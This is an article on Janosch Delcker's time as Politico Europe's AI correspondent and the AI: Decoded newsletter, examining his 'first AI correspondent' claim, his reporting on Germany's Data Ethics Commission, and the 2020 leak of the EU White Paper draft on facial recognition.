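# Janosch Delcker and Politico Europe's AI: Decoded newsletter

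## How Delcker became an AI correspondent and the newsletter began

AI: Decoded was a weekly email newsletter on artificial intelligence policy from Politico Europe, the Brussels-based sister of the American political news outlet Politico. Like other policy newsletters, it was for people who work in the field, such as officials, lobbyists, researchers and campaigners. By all indications, it began under Janosch Delcker, a Berlin journalist who became Politico's full-time AI correspondent in January 2018.

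Delcker covered AI for Politico for nearly three years and left almost five months before the EU proposed its AI Act, which now dominates the subject. He wrote about a series of expert groups, reports and political promises.

### The policy calendar

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines that defined "trustworthy AI" and included a checklist for judging whether a system qualified. On 26 June 2019 it began a trial of the checklist, with comments due by 1 December, and published 33 recommendations to the EU and its member states. Inside Privacy (2019), a blog by lawyers at Covington, covered the group's publications.

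Much of the June document concerned skills, research funding, partnerships between companies and governments, and ways to share data securely. A few items pointed towards law. The group wanted governments to refrain from disproportionate mass surveillance, and it wanted AI systems to disclose that they are not human when they deal with people. It also asked policymakers to consider a compulsory assessment for systems that could significantly affect human lives. The recommendations were not binding. Bihr (2019), in *S06E09 of Connection Problem*, a technology consultant's personal newsletter, recalled that one of the group's ethicists had dissented, objecting to the balance between business and civil society in the membership and to the removal of "red lines", meaning bans on certain uses.

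Meanwhile, in mid-2018, Germany's federal government gave its own Data Ethics Commission one year to develop an ethical and regulatory framework for data, automated decisions and AI, according to Wendehorst (2021), *The Commission‘s Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, a talk by one of the body's two chairs. The Data Ethics Commission (2019) presented its opinion on 23 October 2019, making 75 recommendations and calling for a "European way" in developing the technology. Politico had reported on a draft shortly before.

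By then, Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, wanted "horizontal" legislation on AI, meaning rules that apply across all sectors. Didier Reynders, her choice for justice commissioner, promised the European Parliament a draft within 100 days, as CPO Magazine reported. On 19 February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper, which set out options for regulation but contained no draft law. It proposed the AI Act fourteen months later, on 21 April 2021. *The EU’s AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) described the Act as part of the EU's bid to be a trailblazer in governing the technology. The Act has since become law, though an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

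### From the German parliament to AI

Delcker came to AI through political reporting. He studied literature and media at Humboldt University in Berlin, then earned master's degrees in literature from New York University and in political journalism from Columbia. He had also been a journalism fellow at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and a staff reporter at Spiegel Online, according to *Delcker to exit Politico* (Thompson, 2020), a notice on a trade site about business journalists.

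In 2015 Delcker moved from New York back to Berlin, his hometown, and joined Politico. The Intercept's author page *Janosch Delcker*, from his early years at Politico, describes him as a staff correspondent for German and European politics and does not mention technology. Thompson lists the German parliament and security policy among Delcker's subjects.

Delcker writes on his website that he began covering AI in the mid-2010s, when most people still regarded it as "blue sky research" and technology reporting was "somewhat niche". His appointment in January 2018 therefore turned a subject he already covered into his whole job. He is the only source for the month, but there is other evidence for the job itself. A speaker list for Politico's 2019 AI Summit on the events site Qwoted gives his title as "Artificial Intelligence Correspondent", and Thompson used nearly the same title in November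 2020.

That summit probably helps explain why Politico wanted an AI correspondent. The company held the first one in 2018. GoodAI's *POLITICO AI Summit* (2018), a notice the Czech AI company posted on 20 March that year, about two months after Delcker started, gave the theme as the standards and regulations that could steer AI towards human benefit. Politico advertised the 2019 edition as a way to bring policymakers together with scientists, companies, start-ups and academics, and Delcker was one of the moderators. Politico was selling an event on AI governance while Delcker reported on the subject, and the people it hoped would attend were plausible readers of his coverage.

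Politico Europe had also used email newsletters to try out new subjects. Digiday's *Politico uses pop-up newsletters to test new European markets* describes a series called Global Policy Lab, which ran for five weeks at a time in Germany, France and the UK on topics outside the newsroom's usual areas. The German run covered automation and the economy, and included an article headlined "Why Germany should welcome our robot overlords". There is no evidence that AI: Decoded, a standing weekly, grew out of these five-week experiments.

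### Was he the first?

Delcker's appointment comes with a boast attached, and the boast exists in two sizes.

Delcker makes the more careful claim on his website. In the English text, he calls Politico the first major publication worldwide "to appoint me as its full-time AI Correspondent", which, read literally, means only that no other major outlet had hired him for the job. The German text is clearer that Politico was the first major outlet anywhere to create such a post. The broader claim, that Politico named him "the world's first AI correspondent" in 2018, appears without "major" or "full-time" in re:publica's *Janosch Delcker*, a speaker biography for a Berlin conference on digital culture. Reeperbahn Festival's *Janosch Delcker* contains the same sentence word for word, so the two festivals almost certainly printed one supplied text and should count as one source.

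If "AI correspondent" means a reporter with AI as a regular assignment, the larger claim is wrong, because Jack Clark was covering AI at Bloomberg years earlier. CSET's *Jack Clark*, a profile at a Georgetown University research centre, makes a similar claim for him, calling him "the world's only neural network reporter" during his time at Bloomberg. That overstates how specialised his job was. Business Insider's *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving to join Elon Musk's $1 billion* (2016) gives his beat as Google, AI and Amazon Web Services, and says he had been at Bloomberg since 2014. When he moved to OpenAI in August 2016, OpenAI's *Team update August* credited him with several years of writing about AI and distributed systems, the technology of making many computers work as one.

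Will Knight of MIT Technology Review, who joined the magazine in 2008, is a harder case. MIT Technology Review's *Will Knight* gives his title as Senior Editor for Artificial Intelligence but doesn't show when he got it. The newest article on that page is from October 2019. An older profile, Chineasy's *Will Knight*, calls him simply a senior editor who covers machine intelligence, robots and automation. It mentions a recent feature on AI systems becoming harder to understand as they grow more powerful, most likely the one he published in April 2017. Carnegie Council's *Will Knight* describes him looking back in October 2023 on "a busy decade" of reporting on AI, which would put his start around 2013. He was plainly covering the subject first, but these profiles don't show whether he held a post devoted to it before January 2018.

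The careful claim has more trouble with three reporters who took up the subject in 2017 or were already on it by then:

- Tom Simonite had been at Wired since June 2017. Talking Biz News, the same trade site that carried Thompson's notice, later described his role there as senior writer "focused on artificial intelligence". If that was his assignment from the start, which the wording suggests without quite stating, Wired was about seven months ahead of Politico.
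- Dave Gershgorn appears in a 2017 student project, NYU Journalism's *Artificial intelligence is the next frontier in newsrooms*, as the person who "covers artificial intelligence at Quartz", a business news site. The project lists no other beat for him, but it is a one-line entry in a list of people to follow and hardly a job description.
- Drew Harwell has the firmest date. On 11 December 2017 the Washington Post announced that he would cover how AI and big data were changing American business and society, in a memo that Roush (2017), in *Washington Post taps Harwell to cover AI and big data*, reprinted in full.

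The Washington Post is a major publication, and it announced Harwell's appointment before the month Delcker gives for his own. Delcker's claim could be defended on the strict reading that the phrase "and big data" gave Harwell two subjects, while Delcker had only one. But the topics in the memo include hidden biases in algorithms, robots that learn to read, and AI's effects on fashion, food and childhood, so it is hard to call Harwell's beat anything other than an AI beat.

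The New York Times's hiring of Cade Metz doesn't weaken Delcker's claim, because Metz's title was emerging technologies reporter, a broader job than AI correspondent. Metz had covered the rise of AI, among other subjects, at Wired, and a Times editor's memo published by Talking Biz News emphasized his grasp of neural networks.

Delcker may well have been the first person at a large news organisation with the exact title of AI correspondent and no other duties; none of the earlier reporters clearly had both. He was almost certainly not the first journalist to make a living mainly from covering AI. A narrower claim fits the evidence better, which is that he might have been the first reporter assigned to follow European governments as they decided what to do about AI. None of the earlier reporters had that job. They all worked for American publications and covered technology, companies and the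 effects on society. Proving the claim would take a search of the German, French and British press that nobody seems to have done.

### When the newsletter started

The clearest independent mention of AI: Decoded comes from after Delcker's time. Talking Biz News reported that Melissa Heikkilä, until then a technology reporter at Politico, was now covering AI and "will be anchoring the weekly AI: Decoded newsletter". The notice is undated, but it describes her trips to Brussels as dependent on the pandemic, so it cannot be earlier than 2020. It refers to "the" newsletter and doesn't mention a launch, which suggests the newsletter was already running.

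Delcker may have started AI: Decoded, which is a reasonable inference but undocumented. He held the AI post until the end of November 2020, and Heikkilä took on both the subject and the newsletter. If the newsletter already existed by then, Delcker was the obvious person to have been writing it. However, neither Thompson's notice of his departure nor Delcker's own website mentions it, which is odd if he was proud of it.

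A possible earlier mention of AI: Decoded dates from 24 October 2019, when Bihr discussed Politico's report on the German draft. He called Delcker's reporting "really good" and highly recommended "their newsletter, which is linked above", but did not name it. The only Politico item he had mentioned up to that point was the report on the draft, so the report may itself have been an issue of the newsletter, or the link may have gone somewhere else. "Their" fits a Politico newsletter better than a personal one of Delcker's. AI: Decoded is the natural candidate, given the subject and the reporter, but a general Politico technology newsletter would fit Bihr's sentence just as well.

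The 2019 POLITICO AI Summit is a likely source of an earlier mention, since Politico would presumably have promoted a new AI newsletter to attendees who worked on AI policy. *Takeaways from the POLITICO AI Summit 2019* (Havrda, 2019) is the most detailed independent account of the event. Havrda, who took part in a session on the future of work and co-chaired a working group on AI ethics, wrote about retraining, job losses and how the EU might use AI to prepare for both. He mentioned neither Delcker nor a newsletter, but this is weak evidence because attendees who write about a conference rarely describe the organiser's other products.

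The newsletter probably didn't launch before January 2018, because Politico had no full-time AI correspondent to write it until then. It was running by 24 October 2019 if Bihr meant AI: Decoded, and otherwise by the time Heikkilä took over, more than a year later. "Around 2019" is a fair guess. Politico's back issues would presumably give the month, but no independent account does.

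## What the newsletter reported, for whom and from what sources

Outsiders wrote very little about AI: Decoded while Delcker was at Politico, and most of what they wrote concerns his individual articles. Those articles show fairly well how he worked, but they show much less about the newsletter.

### Readers and format

Bihr is the only reader from those years known to have recommended the newsletter in writing, if AI: Decoded is the one he meant. He fits the intended audience well. He worked in Berlin, ran a small research and strategy firm, and in October 2019 was interviewing people across the field for a project on "AI made in Europe". Although he read German and had registered for the event where the Data Ethics Commission would present its opinion, he took most of what he knew about the opinion from Delcker's English summary.

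One consultant doesn't represent the whole readership, and no independent account gives a subscriber count or divides the readers into officials, lobbyists and researchers. It is therefore impossible to establish how many people in Brussels read the newsletter or whether any of them acted on what they read.

Independent accounts don't describe the newsletter's recurring sections either, though Talking Biz News called it weekly. The passage Bihr copied from Delcker's report on the German draft gives a small hint about style. It opens with a fragment that has no main verb, then lists the findings in a few short sentences, and Bihr called the piece "quick to skim". That style would suit a newsletter or a short item on Politico's website equally well.

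### Sources

More is known about Delcker's sources, because Bihr discussed two of his articles in the same letter. One relied on an unpublished government document, the draft of the German opinion. Nobody has said publicly who gave it to Politico. The daily Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung also reported some of the recommendations, so Delcker was probably not the only journalist with access to them.

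The other article drew on a company source, Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, who was leaving for the German online fashion retailer Zalando. Delcker described the research centres and partnerships that Herbrich had set up for Amazon in Tübingen, Dresden and Berlin. Herbrich told him that Germany had supported AI research when it was unpopular. In the late 1990s, when Herbrich finished his doctorate in Berlin, most people who wanted a job quickly went into computer graphics or databases. He thought this patience explained the strength of German basic research, but his account is flattering and he had built his career on that research. The article also contained facts that were new to Bihr, who had heard about the tower Amazon planned in Berlin but admitted to "a massive blind spot" about how much AI research the company did across Germany.

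### What the German draft proposed

The report on the Data Ethics Commission is the best example of Delcker's work, because the published opinion is available to check it against.

The German government had asked specifically about AI, but the Data Ethics Commission declined to treat it separately. It considered AI one of many kinds of "algorithmic system", with much the same ethical and legal problems as the others. Delcker told his readers that "algorithmic system" was a bureaucratic way of describing essentially everything that counts as AI. This explanation was useful but too narrow, because the term would also cover a program that learns nothing and scores loan applicants with a fixed formula.

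The commission wanted to sort these systems by their potential for harm, which it defined as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how many people the system affects and what damage it could do to society. Likelihood depends partly on how much of the decision the software makes and whether anyone can reverse the result. It can also matter whether the operator is a public authority or a company with a lot of market power. The published opinion has five levels.

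| Level | Potential for harm | What the commission recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | Nothing beyond the general quality requirements for any product |
| 2 | Some | A published risk assessment and labelling; where needed, disclosure to supervisors, checks once the system is in use, and rights to information for the people affected |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, possibly a licence before use |
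| 4 | Serious | In addition, stricter oversight and transparency, up to publishing the data, the model and the weight of each factor, and giving regulators a live connection to the system |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

The commission left lawmakers to write the test that would assign products to levels. It expected them to judge the people and software together, from the training data to the way an office uses the results. It set a higher starting point for public authorities, whose systems would usually count as particularly sensitive and need at least a comprehensive risk assessment.

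The commission wanted all this to go into a new EU regulation that would set requirements across sectors on matters such as transparency, the rights of affected people and supervision. EU and national rules for individual sectors would then add detail. The commission also wanted the regulation to be more flexible than EU data protection law, and it pointed out that a system can harm people without processing personal data.

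### How accurate was the report?

Delcker got the main structure right. Bihr quotes him as reporting five risk levels, a ban at the fifth, and common rules in European law for public bodies and companies across sectors. He also reported the commission's advice that lawmakers drop the idea of giving AI systems legal personality, which the published opinion confirms. The commission called the idea ethically indefensible if it rested on a supposed equivalence between humans and machines, and useless if it merely created a new type of company. It preferred to hold operators liable for their systems roughly as they are for their staff. For example, a bank that uses an autonomous system to check creditworthiness should be at least as liable to its customers as if an employee had done it.

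On EU rules, at least, the draft was already close to the final text. The report contained the translated phrase "regulating algorithmic systems with common horizontal requirements in European law". In the German version of its summary, the Datenethikkommission used nearly identical words, recommending "allgemeine horizontale Vorgaben im Recht der Europäischen Union".

The details match less well:

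- **Transparency.** Delcker placed tough transparency duties at levels 3 and 4. In the published opinion some already apply at level 2, though the toughest belong to level 4.
- **Licensing.** The distinctive addition at level 3 is a licence before use. It does not appear in the passage Bihr quoted, and companies would probably have wanted to know about it before anything else.
- **Labels.** Delcker reported visible labels for high-risk applications. The commission wanted them from level 2 upwards, and at any level where people might mistake a machine for a human in an ethically troubling way.
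- **The ban.** Delcker wrote that systems at level 5 would be "outright banned", while the final text also allows a partial ban.

Some of these differences may come from changes to the draft and others from summarizing a long document in a few lines. Either way, a reader who relied on the early report would have underestimated how far down the scale the duties reached.

Bihr also understood the document to recommend a central data protection authority, a point he credited partly to the Frankfurter Allgemeine. The published opinion is much more hesitant. It first calls for better cooperation among Germany's many data protection authorities, and says the government should consider a federal body only if that fails. Even then, the federal body would cover only the private sector, and the states would continue to supervise public bodies.

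Bihr also told his readers to remember EUVAS, the German acronym for the proposed regulation, because such things "tend to stick around". In its English summary, however, the commission calls the regulation EU-ASR.

### What an early report was worth

Readers had only a short head start, probably a few days. Bihr's letter is dated the day after the commission presented its opinion, but he wrote as though the opinion were still about to appear, so he was relying on Delcker's report in place of the document even after its release. The list of members in the English summary is dated 10 October. If the text was also nearly settled by then, the leak gave readers time to prepare a response but little chance to change the text.

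Delcker's English summary was useful for somewhat longer. The Data Ethics Commission issued a short English version in October 2019, but *Germany opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2020), a notice from the International Institute of Communications, announced the English translation of the full opinion only on 3 March 2020. By then the European Commission had published its White Paper. Even the official translation needs some care, because Level 1 in the German covers systems with no or "geringem" (low) potential for harm, while the English has "negligible", a difference that could matter in a legal dispute.

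Within a day, Fortune published a competing English-language article, *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here’s What the Future May Hold* (Meyer, 2019). It covered the licences and the changes to liability, and included reactions to the published text, which an early report on a draft could hardly contain. Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, said that if the EU followed Germany it would set a global standard for how to fail in the digital economy. Marit Hansen, a member of the Data Ethics Commission and data protection commissioner for the state of Schleswig-Holstein, replied that regulation also helps companies, because they then know what guarantees to demand from suppliers.

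The most useful criticism Meyer reported came from AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that welcomed some of the commission's ideas but found parts of the opinion "blurry". It noted that thousands of systems were already in use and that several might fall between the levels. This is a serious problem for the scheme, since every duty depends on a system's level and the commission had left others to assign the levels.

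Meyer treated the German opinion as a forecast of EU policy, because German ideas had already shaped the EU's data protection law and the incoming Commission president was German. Delcker compared it with earlier advice to the European Commission from its own High-Level Expert Group and concluded that the two conflicted.

### Did Berlin contradict Brussels?

Delcker cited a sentence from the Expert Group's June 2019 recommendations, "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation should be avoided", and thought a call for horizontal EU rules went directly against it. Bihr wasn't sure it did, but he had read neither document and Delcker had at least seen the German draft, so Bihr leaned towards trusting him.

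Delcker's reading has some merit. The Data Ethics Commission named the legal instrument it wanted, divided all algorithmic systems into five levels and suggested that regulators might monitor some of them through a live connection. This is much more prescriptive than anything the Expert Group is reported to have proposed. techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, objected even to the compulsory assessment that the Expert Group had asked policymakers to consider. It complained in *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that the group was ignoring existing law and putting extra burdens on companies, and it would presumably have objected more strongly to the German plan.

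But in the sentence Delcker relied on, the Expert Group was warning about the style of regulation. It added, in a passage techUK also quoted, that working from principles is often preferable where technology changes quickly. Elsewhere in the same document it called for oversight and new rules, which techUK saw as a contradiction. Smuha (2019), the group's former coordinator, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the recommendations were supposed to advise on an adequate regulatory framework "beyond ethical guidance", so the call for oversight and new rules should not have come as a surprise.

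The Expert Group's other proposals look a lot like the German ones. Ní Cheallacháin's *An EU Approach to AI*, a summary for the Irish think tank IIEA, lists risk classes with regulation proportionate to the risk, "red lines", a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, and advice against legal personality for AI. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a list of highlights from the Dutch AI organisation ALLAI, includes a risk-based approach to new regulation, with a precautionary one for especially risky AI. The Expert Group and the German body had also noticed the same gap in data protection law. According to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), the Expert Group worried that the law might protect people too little because its transparency requirements leave out non-personal data.

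The Data Ethics Commission gave almost the same warning as the Expert Group, writing that overly rigid laws that try to settle every detail could stifle progress and leave German companies unable to keep up with the rest of the world. It wanted rules open enough to adapt as the technology changed. Delcker apparently described the horizontal requirements as broad rules that "spell out key principles", which is very close to what the Expert Group said it preferred.

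Bihr's doubt was therefore better founded than his deference. The two bodies agreed on regulating by risk and on avoiding needless detail, but the Germans wanted more detail and earlier legislation. "Conflict" is too strong a word, but the comparison was still worth making because a reader in Brussels who had followed only the Expert Group would have learned that a national advisory body was now asking for a specific EU law.

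### Nemitz on ethics and law

In October 2018, a year before the German opinion, Delcker posted a thread about *Constitutional Democracy and Technology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an academic paper by Paul Nemitz, a senior adviser in the European Commission's justice department.

Nemitz argued that a few large technology companies had accumulated power through their money, their control of much of the infrastructure for public debate, their vast stores of personal data and their dominance of AI development. He thought voluntary ethics codes could not restrain power on that scale, because nobody can enforce them and no parliament has voted on them. He would leave some questions to ethics, but thought anything that touches fundamental rights or is important to the state needs binding law. He rejected the common objection that law is too slow for technology, citing the EU's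 data protection rules as general enough to outlast particular products.

Delcker's choice was well timed, because the Expert Group was then writing its ethics guidelines and the paper was by a serving EU official who thought such guidelines would not be enough. Smuha records that the group published a first draft on 18 December 2018. A thread suits a long legal argument because the writer has to break it into short steps, which helps people who will never open the journal. The thread shows what Delcker was reading and chose to share, but he posted it on social media and not in AI: Decoded, so it isn't evidence of what the newsletter contained.

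It also does not show that Delcker agreed. Nemitz made the case for binding law, and a reporter on this subject had good reason to explain it whatever his own view. Nemitz was also one of the 16 members of the Data Ethics Commission, which took the same position in its opinion a year later. The members wrote that regulation was necessary and that ethical principles could not replace it, particularly where fundamental rights require the elected legislature to decide.

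## How it compared with other coverage before the AI Act

Delcker had many competitors in Brussels, and AI: Decoded was not the only newsletter on its subject. Whether it was an early, dedicated venue for European AI policy news depends on how strictly one defines "early" and "dedicated".

The newsletter can fairly be called "early" if it was running before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, "dedicated" if AI policy was its only subject, and "European" if it covered the EU institutions and national governments for people who deal with them.

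### Early

AI: Decoded almost certainly passes the first test, and by eighteen months if it was the newsletter Bihr recommended in October 2019.

The newsletter was less early relative to the policy itself. When it started in 2019, there were already many EU documents that mentioned AI, though no draft law. Niklas and Dencik, in *European Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a working paper on the EU bodies involved, counted the documents in the EU's legal database that mentioned AI and found more than 240 in 2018 and almost 170 in 2019, after a surge of interest that began in 2017. That count could include documents mainly about other subjects, such as the space programme. But the Commission had also published a strategy paper wholly about AI in April 2018, and 24 EU countries and Norway signed a declaration on cooperation the same year.

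AI newsletters also existed outside the EU by then. Jack Clark, a former Bloomberg reporter, began Import AI in 2016, mainly to summarise research papers. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, began ChinAI in 2018 to translate Chinese writing on AI. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology publishes a third well-known newsletter, policy.ai. On 28 February 2019, Muehlhauser (2019) reported the centre's launch in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. The newsletter cannot be older than the centre, and it may be about the same age as AI: Decoded.

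### Dedicated and European

None of those three had Brussels as its main subject. Friedland's summaries of early issues, in *policy.ai*, cover Pentagon contracts, semiconductors, Chinese rules on deepfakes and a US senator's criticism of a White House memo. Their only EU item is about a possible facial recognition system for the whole bloc.

The general EU news services covered Brussels closely, but AI was one subject among many. Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* appeared in a daily bulletin that also had sections on the European Parliament, finance, foreign affairs and the Court of Justice. Euractiv, an EU news site, covered a similarly wide range of subjects.

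The Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel sells a policy briefing called Background Digitalisierung & KI. In an advertising brochure, Tagesspiegel (2026) describes its readers as experts in start-ups, research institutes and political institutions, who seem similar to the readers Politico wanted. But the briefing also covers broadband, the digital economy and the digitisation of public offices, and it focuses mainly on Germany. The brochure doesn't include the date the briefing began.

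The European AI Newsletter was a much more serious rival. Charlotte Stix, a former Commission official who had contributed to the EU's AI strategy, compiled it and covered AI policy across the EU. DigiChina's *Charlotte Stix*, a biography on a Stanford website, describes the newsletter as "widely seen as the definitive resource" on the subject. Knowledge4Innovation's *Charlotte Stix* uses the same phrase, so Stix probably supplied it. The second biography adds that the newsletter had more than 1,900 subscribers and came out "bi-monthly", which could mean twice a month or every two months. If the definitive newsletter on EU AI policy had about 1,900 subscribers, the audience for the subject was small.

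Stix's newsletter was probably running by the first half of 2020, and it could be older than AI: Decoded. Neither biography gives a start date, but the Stanford one describes Stix as a current Cambridge researcher who already runs the newsletter. The other lists Cambridge as a former job and gives Stix's latest post as coordinator of the High-Level Expert Group, which finished its work in mid-2020.

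So AI: Decoded was not the only publication to meet all three tests, and possibly not the first. It differed from Stix's newsletter in an important way, because Politico had a full-time reporter whose job was to obtain documents before they were published. Stix produced her newsletter in her spare time, and the Stanford biography says she "collates" it, which suggests a digest of other people's news. She also worked on the policy herself, as a Commission official and later as coordinator of its expert group.

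*The EU AI Act Newsletter*, the best-known newsletter in the field today, came later. *The AI Act* (Uuk, 2021), its sign-up page, is dated 27 August 2021. It offers fortnightly news of the law and calls the newsletter the "go-to resource for EU policymakers". The page also claims over 40,000 subscribers, though that figure was probably added later. Uuk's newsletter reached issue 92 in December 2025. At one issue a fortnight, that takes about three and a half years, so regular publication may have begun only in 2022. The publisher is the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation on the EU's register of lobbyists, so policymakers who rely on the newsletter are getting their news from a group that wants to influence them.

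### The White Paper leak

The clearest comparison between Politico and its competitors comes from January 2020, when several newsrooms obtained a draft of the Commission's White Paper on AI.

The draft was 18 pages long and dated from December. Stolton, in *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, written for Euractiv, found five options in it:

- a voluntary label for trustworthy AI
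- rules for public authorities and for facial recognition
- binding requirements for high-risk uses
- changes to safety and liability law
- supervision by national authorities

The Commission leaned towards combining the last three options. The ban that made headlines was part of the option on public authorities and facial recognition, which the Commission did not favour.

The ban would have stopped public bodies and companies from using facial recognition in public places while officials worked out how to assess its effects and manage the risks. *AI*, a summary of the draft by the Brussels trade association Eurosmart, mentions exceptions for research and, subject to a court decision, for security. Stolton pointed out that a ban could disrupt Germany's plan to put automatic facial recognition in 134 railway stations and 14 airports. The Commission wrote that a ban "might hamper the development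 and uptake of this technology", as Drozdiak (2020) reported for Bloomberg in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*. The Commission preferred to apply existing data protection law.

Reports disagreed about how long the ban would last. Stolton quoted the draft as saying "a definite period (e.g. 3–5 years)", so three to five years was only an example and the Commission had not settled on a length. Politico and Reuters both wrote "up to five years", which is defensible. The Next Web's *Oh great, the EU has ditched its facial recognition ban* (2020) and The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech* called it a five-year moratorium, as if the Commission had decided on the length. A report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gave two to three years, which matches none of the other accounts and is probably a mistake.

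### Who had it first

Muhlberg's *EU Ponders Temporary Facial Recognition Ban* credits Euractiv with obtaining the draft first, on 17 January. That looks wrong, because *EU Leaders to Consider Ban on Face Surveillance* (2020), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC, was already quoting Politico's report on 16 January. Reuters also published that day, according to Brasuell's *EU Could Ban Facial Recognition Tech in Public* (2020), and a passage in Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas* shows that Reuters had seen the proposals itself. Bloomberg, which had its own copy of the draft, followed on 17 January.

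Politico was therefore either first by at most a day or tied for first. EPIC names neither the reporter nor AI: Decoded, so it is unclear whether Delcker got the story or whether it ran in the newsletter.

Euractiv put the whole draft online, which was more useful than being first. Readers could then check the reporting, and on one point they needed to. Stolton wrote that a use of AI would count as high-risk if it either belonged to a sensitive sector such as healthcare or threatened serious harm or legal consequences. Gasparotti and Harta (2020) explain in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, a think-tank assessment based on Euractiv's copy, that it had to meet both criteria, and Eurosmart read the draft the same way. On Stolton's version, a program that orders bandages for a hospital would be high-risk simply because hospitals belong to healthcare.

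The idea of a ban disappeared quickly, and a version dated 21 January that Agence Europe read no longer mentioned it. Biometric Update's *EU no longer considering facial recognition ban in public spaces* credits Reuters and Euractiv for its account of a later draft. The sentence it quotes about mass surveillance is so close to Agence Europe's that they probably all had the same text. Reuters reported the change on 30 January, in an article The Star published as *European Union drops idea of facial recognition ban in public areas* (2020).

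| Version | Outlets known to have reported it | Facial recognition in public places |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 draft | Politico, Reuters, Euractiv, Bloomberg | A possible temporary ban, "e.g. 3–5 years", which the Commission did not favour |
| 21 January 2020 draft | Agence Europe, and probably Reuters and Euractiv | No ban; "clear criteria" for whom mass surveillance may identify |
| February 2020 draft | Financial Times | No EU ban; member states may decide for themselves |
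| White Paper, 19 February 2020 | Published by the Commission | Existing law applies; a public debate on possible exceptions |

Politico may well have covered the later drafts too. But someone who read only Reuters and Euractiv that winter would have learned of the ban within a day of Politico's readers, and also learned when it was dropped.

Agence Europe reported that in the January version the Commission had also dropped specific duties for public administrations and now wanted independent audits and test centres to check high-risk systems before use. Lower-risk systems might be checked only after an alleged breach or abuse. The Commission had also added that its horizontal framework should not be "overly prescriptive", to spare small firms. Delcker had quoted nearly the same phrase from the Expert Group three months earlier, so he had picked out a sentence that mattered in Brussels.

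### Who cited Politico, and did it matter?

The leak also produced the best evidence of who was using Politico's AI coverage. Two organisations used the news almost immediately. EPIC, a campaign group, used the report to promote a petition for a moratorium, which more than 100 organisations had backed the previous autumn. Eurosmart, a trade association, credited both Euractiv and Politico in its summary and invited questions about the draft.

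Researchers had less use for the newsletter. Gasparotti and Harta cited Euractiv for the draft and for a speech by Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, but never cited Politico. Niklas and Dencik's history of how EU AI policy began relies on EU documents and academic books. This is normal, because scholars prefer a document to a news story about it, and Euractiv had made the draft available. No official EU document is known to cite AI: Decoded, but officials seldom cite the newsletters they read.

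Being cited is not the same as changing policy. The closest test is the ban, which was gone from a draft dated five days after Politico's report. Although that timing is consistent with publicity having an effect, the Commission needed no push from the press, because it had argued against a ban in the same document that raised the idea. The Next Web reported that a person with direct knowledge of the talks had told the Financial Times that campaigners liked the ban and the security community opposed it. Those pressures would have existed without any leak. If publicity did speed up the decision, it came from at least four newsrooms.

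The leak more plausibly affected the argument after the decision. Because people knew that the Commission had considered a moratorium, critics could attack it for retreating from one as well as ask for a ban. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* records such criticism on 19 February, the day the White Paper came out.

### After Delcker

Delcker announced his departure in November 2020 without naming his next employer, but told his Twitter followers that he was staying "in journalism and on the tech beat", Thompson reported. From 2021 to 2025 he was chief technology correspondent at Deutsche Welle, where he presented documentaries on AI from around the world, according to the Reeperbahn Festival. The festival's biography now calls him a "tech journalist and futurist" and lists no employer after Deutsche Welle.

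In late 2024, the German publisher C.H. Beck published Delcker's book *Der Gedanken-Code* ("The Thought Code"). Its subtitle outlines his argument that artificial intelligence is decoding how people think but that people can still keep control. The newsletter's title also referred to decoding, but of AI rather than human thought.

Heikkilä is the only later writer of AI: Decoded named in an independent source. According to her SXSW London speaker biography, she moved to MIT Technology Review in May 2022. If she took over soon after Delcker left, she was writing the newsletter when the Commission proposed the AI Act. There is no independent account of who wrote AI: Decoded after she left, or of when it stopped.
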